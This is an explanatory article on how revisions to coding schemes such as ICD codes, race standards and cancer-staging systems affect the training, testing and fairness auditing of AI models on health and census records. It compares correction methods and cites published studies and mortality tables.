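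Links between old and new categories let a model learn from old records in two ways. For example, ICD-10 split the ICD-9 code for a third-degree burn of the abdominal wall into burns and corrosions. Suppose a model gives a patient with the old code a 60% chance of a burn, 20% of a corrosion and 20% of something else. Training can compare the combined 80% for burn and corrosion with the old label, so the model learns from the record without anyone deciding which injury it was. Alternatively, the software can rule out "something else", because the old code excludes it, and use the rescaled probabilities, 75% for a burn and 25% for a corrosion, as a provisional label.

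This works less well when a revision also merges or rearranges categories. On street scenes whose new labels did both, a method that relied on these links scored 31.04, compared with 31.05 for training on both sets of labels. The 2020 race recode poses the same problem, because people in the new multiracial category came from several old categories.

*CLEO* (2024), a later paper motivated by self-driving cars, found shortcomings in existing methods for adding categories to a model when the old categories are also being refined, and proposed a first method for that case. Both papers used images. In hospital records, new labels cost the developer little because coders already assign them for billing, which strengthens the case for using new data. But Lin and colleagues kept the kinds of image the same between periods, whereas a hospital's patients and treatments change along with its codes.

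An auditor who wants to know whether a model treated Korean patients fairly in 2015 has to find out which of that year's patients were Korean, and labelling new patients won't provide that information.

### Testing a model on later records

All these corrections require someone to notice that a category has changed. A simple check is to train a model on records up to a given year and test it on each later year. Researchers in health AI have rarely done this. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, looked at how papers split their data into training and test sets:

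| Papers | Trained or tested a model | Ignored time | Split by time | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health AI conference, 2022 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Health AI conference, first 20 papers of 2021 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| The journal *Radiology*, 2022–2023 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |

The sample is small, and it is more than three years old, so practice may have improved. Part of the problem is that hospitals often remove dates from records to protect privacy, so researchers cannot split the records by time.

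Zhou and colleagues ran the check on six sources of medical data. A US cancer registry gave the clearest example of a change in coding. In 1983 the registry introduced a new set of codes for how far a cancer had spread, and the AUC of models predicting five-year survival from lung cancer suddenly rose. The AUC rose again in 1988, when a more detailed set replaced the first. After the registry dropped the second set in 2003, many models that had relied on it got much worse. A random split across all years would have hidden these changes in performance, as it did in the sepsis experiment.

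The choice of training years can also affect how well a model copes with a change of category. In the lung cancer registry, models trained on only the four most recent years available at training lost accuracy in 2003, when some codes went missing, if all four years came after 1988. Models trained on the registry's whole history did not, probably because they had also learned to predict survival without those codes. But in national COVID data, training on recent months worked better than training on the whole history. Using the whole history is also risky when the definition of the outcome has changed.

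More sophisticated methods adapt a model to new data by assuming a particular kind of dataset shift, such as a change in the inputs alone. Zhou and colleagues note that none of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold in the medical data they studied. A drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to check whether the codes have changed, but it doesn't show which correction to apply.

### Which data each method needs

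| Method | Data needed | What it provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparability ratio | Totals for the same records under both schemes | Adjusted totals |
| Bridging model | People who answered both versions of a question, with their age, location and so on | Adjusted group sizes, including local ones |
| Misclassification matrix | A double-coded sample of individual records | Adjusted totals, and a model that predicts the new category |
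| Training on broad and narrow labels | Old and new records, and a crosswalk showing which new categories fit inside which old ones | A model that predicts the narrower categories |
| Testing by year | Dated records | A warning that something changed |
| Recoding the original answers | The answers, and both coding rules | Each person's category under either rule |

If no double-coded records exist, the best remedy is usually to create some. An analyst who has the original answers or clinical notes can draw a random sample and ask coders to apply the other rule. With 500 records, an estimate that 20% of people change category has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The analyst needs to draw separate, larger samples for small groups.

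If only the codes remain, the analyst can ask a new group of people both versions of the question, as the health survey did, although one answer may influence the other. If the analyst lacks the money or permission for that, it's safer to use broad categories that the change didn't affect, such as "any diabetes code" or "Hispanic of any race". If that isn't possible either, an auditor can report bounds on the gap or compare groups only within years that share a definition. The official crosswalk alone is a weaker basis for correction because it doesn't show how people used the codes.

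### Keeping records that can be recoded

Much of this work would be unnecessary if every label were stored with the original answer, the version of the category scheme and the coding rule. For the Argentine in the 2020 census, the record would include the ticked box "White", the written word "Argentina", the 1997 race standard and the 2020 census rule alongside the final code. If the rule changed, software could apply the new one to the same answer. The agency could code the deaths twice because it still had what doctors had written on the certificates.

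The cancer registry already stores part of this information in a field that records which system coders used to describe the spread of a tumour. In Zhou and colleagues' breast cancer data, this field shows a four-digit system for 9.5% of patients, a ten-digit system for 43.8% and a thirteen-digit system for 11.4%, and is blank for the rest. Later records have separate fields for the original and current versions of the coding system.

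Developers need to be careful about using the version number as an input. In the registry data, it was among the most important inputs for predicting survival from lung cancer. The number can't affect a tumour, but it shows roughly when a patient was diagnosed, and treatments improve over time. When the next version arrives, the model will receive a value that wasn't in its training data. The version number can still help a model trained on mixed definitions to distinguish them, as long as the developer tests the model on records from after the latest change.

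Storing original answers also creates a privacy risk, since a rare ancestry combined with an age and a county could identify someone. An agency can keep the answers private, publish only the category codes and the classification versions, and recode the records itself when researchers need a consistent series.

When a definition changes, the most useful thing an agency or auditor can publish is one set of results under both definitions. Heron (2021), in *Comparability of Race-specific Mortality Data Based on 1977 Versus 1997 Reporting Standards*, did this for US deaths in 2018, when the statistics agency stopped using bridged race in its official death rates:

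| Non-Hispanic group | Deaths, bridged race | Deaths, one race only | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2,188,349 | 2,182,552 | −0.3% |
| Black | 343,393 | 341,408 | −0.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 19,491 | 17,790 | −8.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 75,266 | 72,045 | −4.3% |

Every group had fewer deaths under the newer standard because multiracial people have their own category. But the age-adjusted death rate for Black people rose by 1.5%, because the change reduced their population count by a larger percentage than their death count. The effect also varied by place. In Hawaii, the death rate for Asians and Pacific Islanders was 10.3% lower under the newer standard.

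Someone auditing an AI model can use an overlap year in the same way. Suppose the gap between two groups' error rates is 4 percentage points in 2019 under the old codes and 7.5 points in 2021 under the new ones. The 2020 data have both sets of codes, and the gap that year is 4.5 points with the old codes and 7 with the new. The change of definition accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 extra points, and the remaining point reflects changes in the model, the people or their circumstances. If the model also uses the category as an input, the auditor has to run it with each set of codes.
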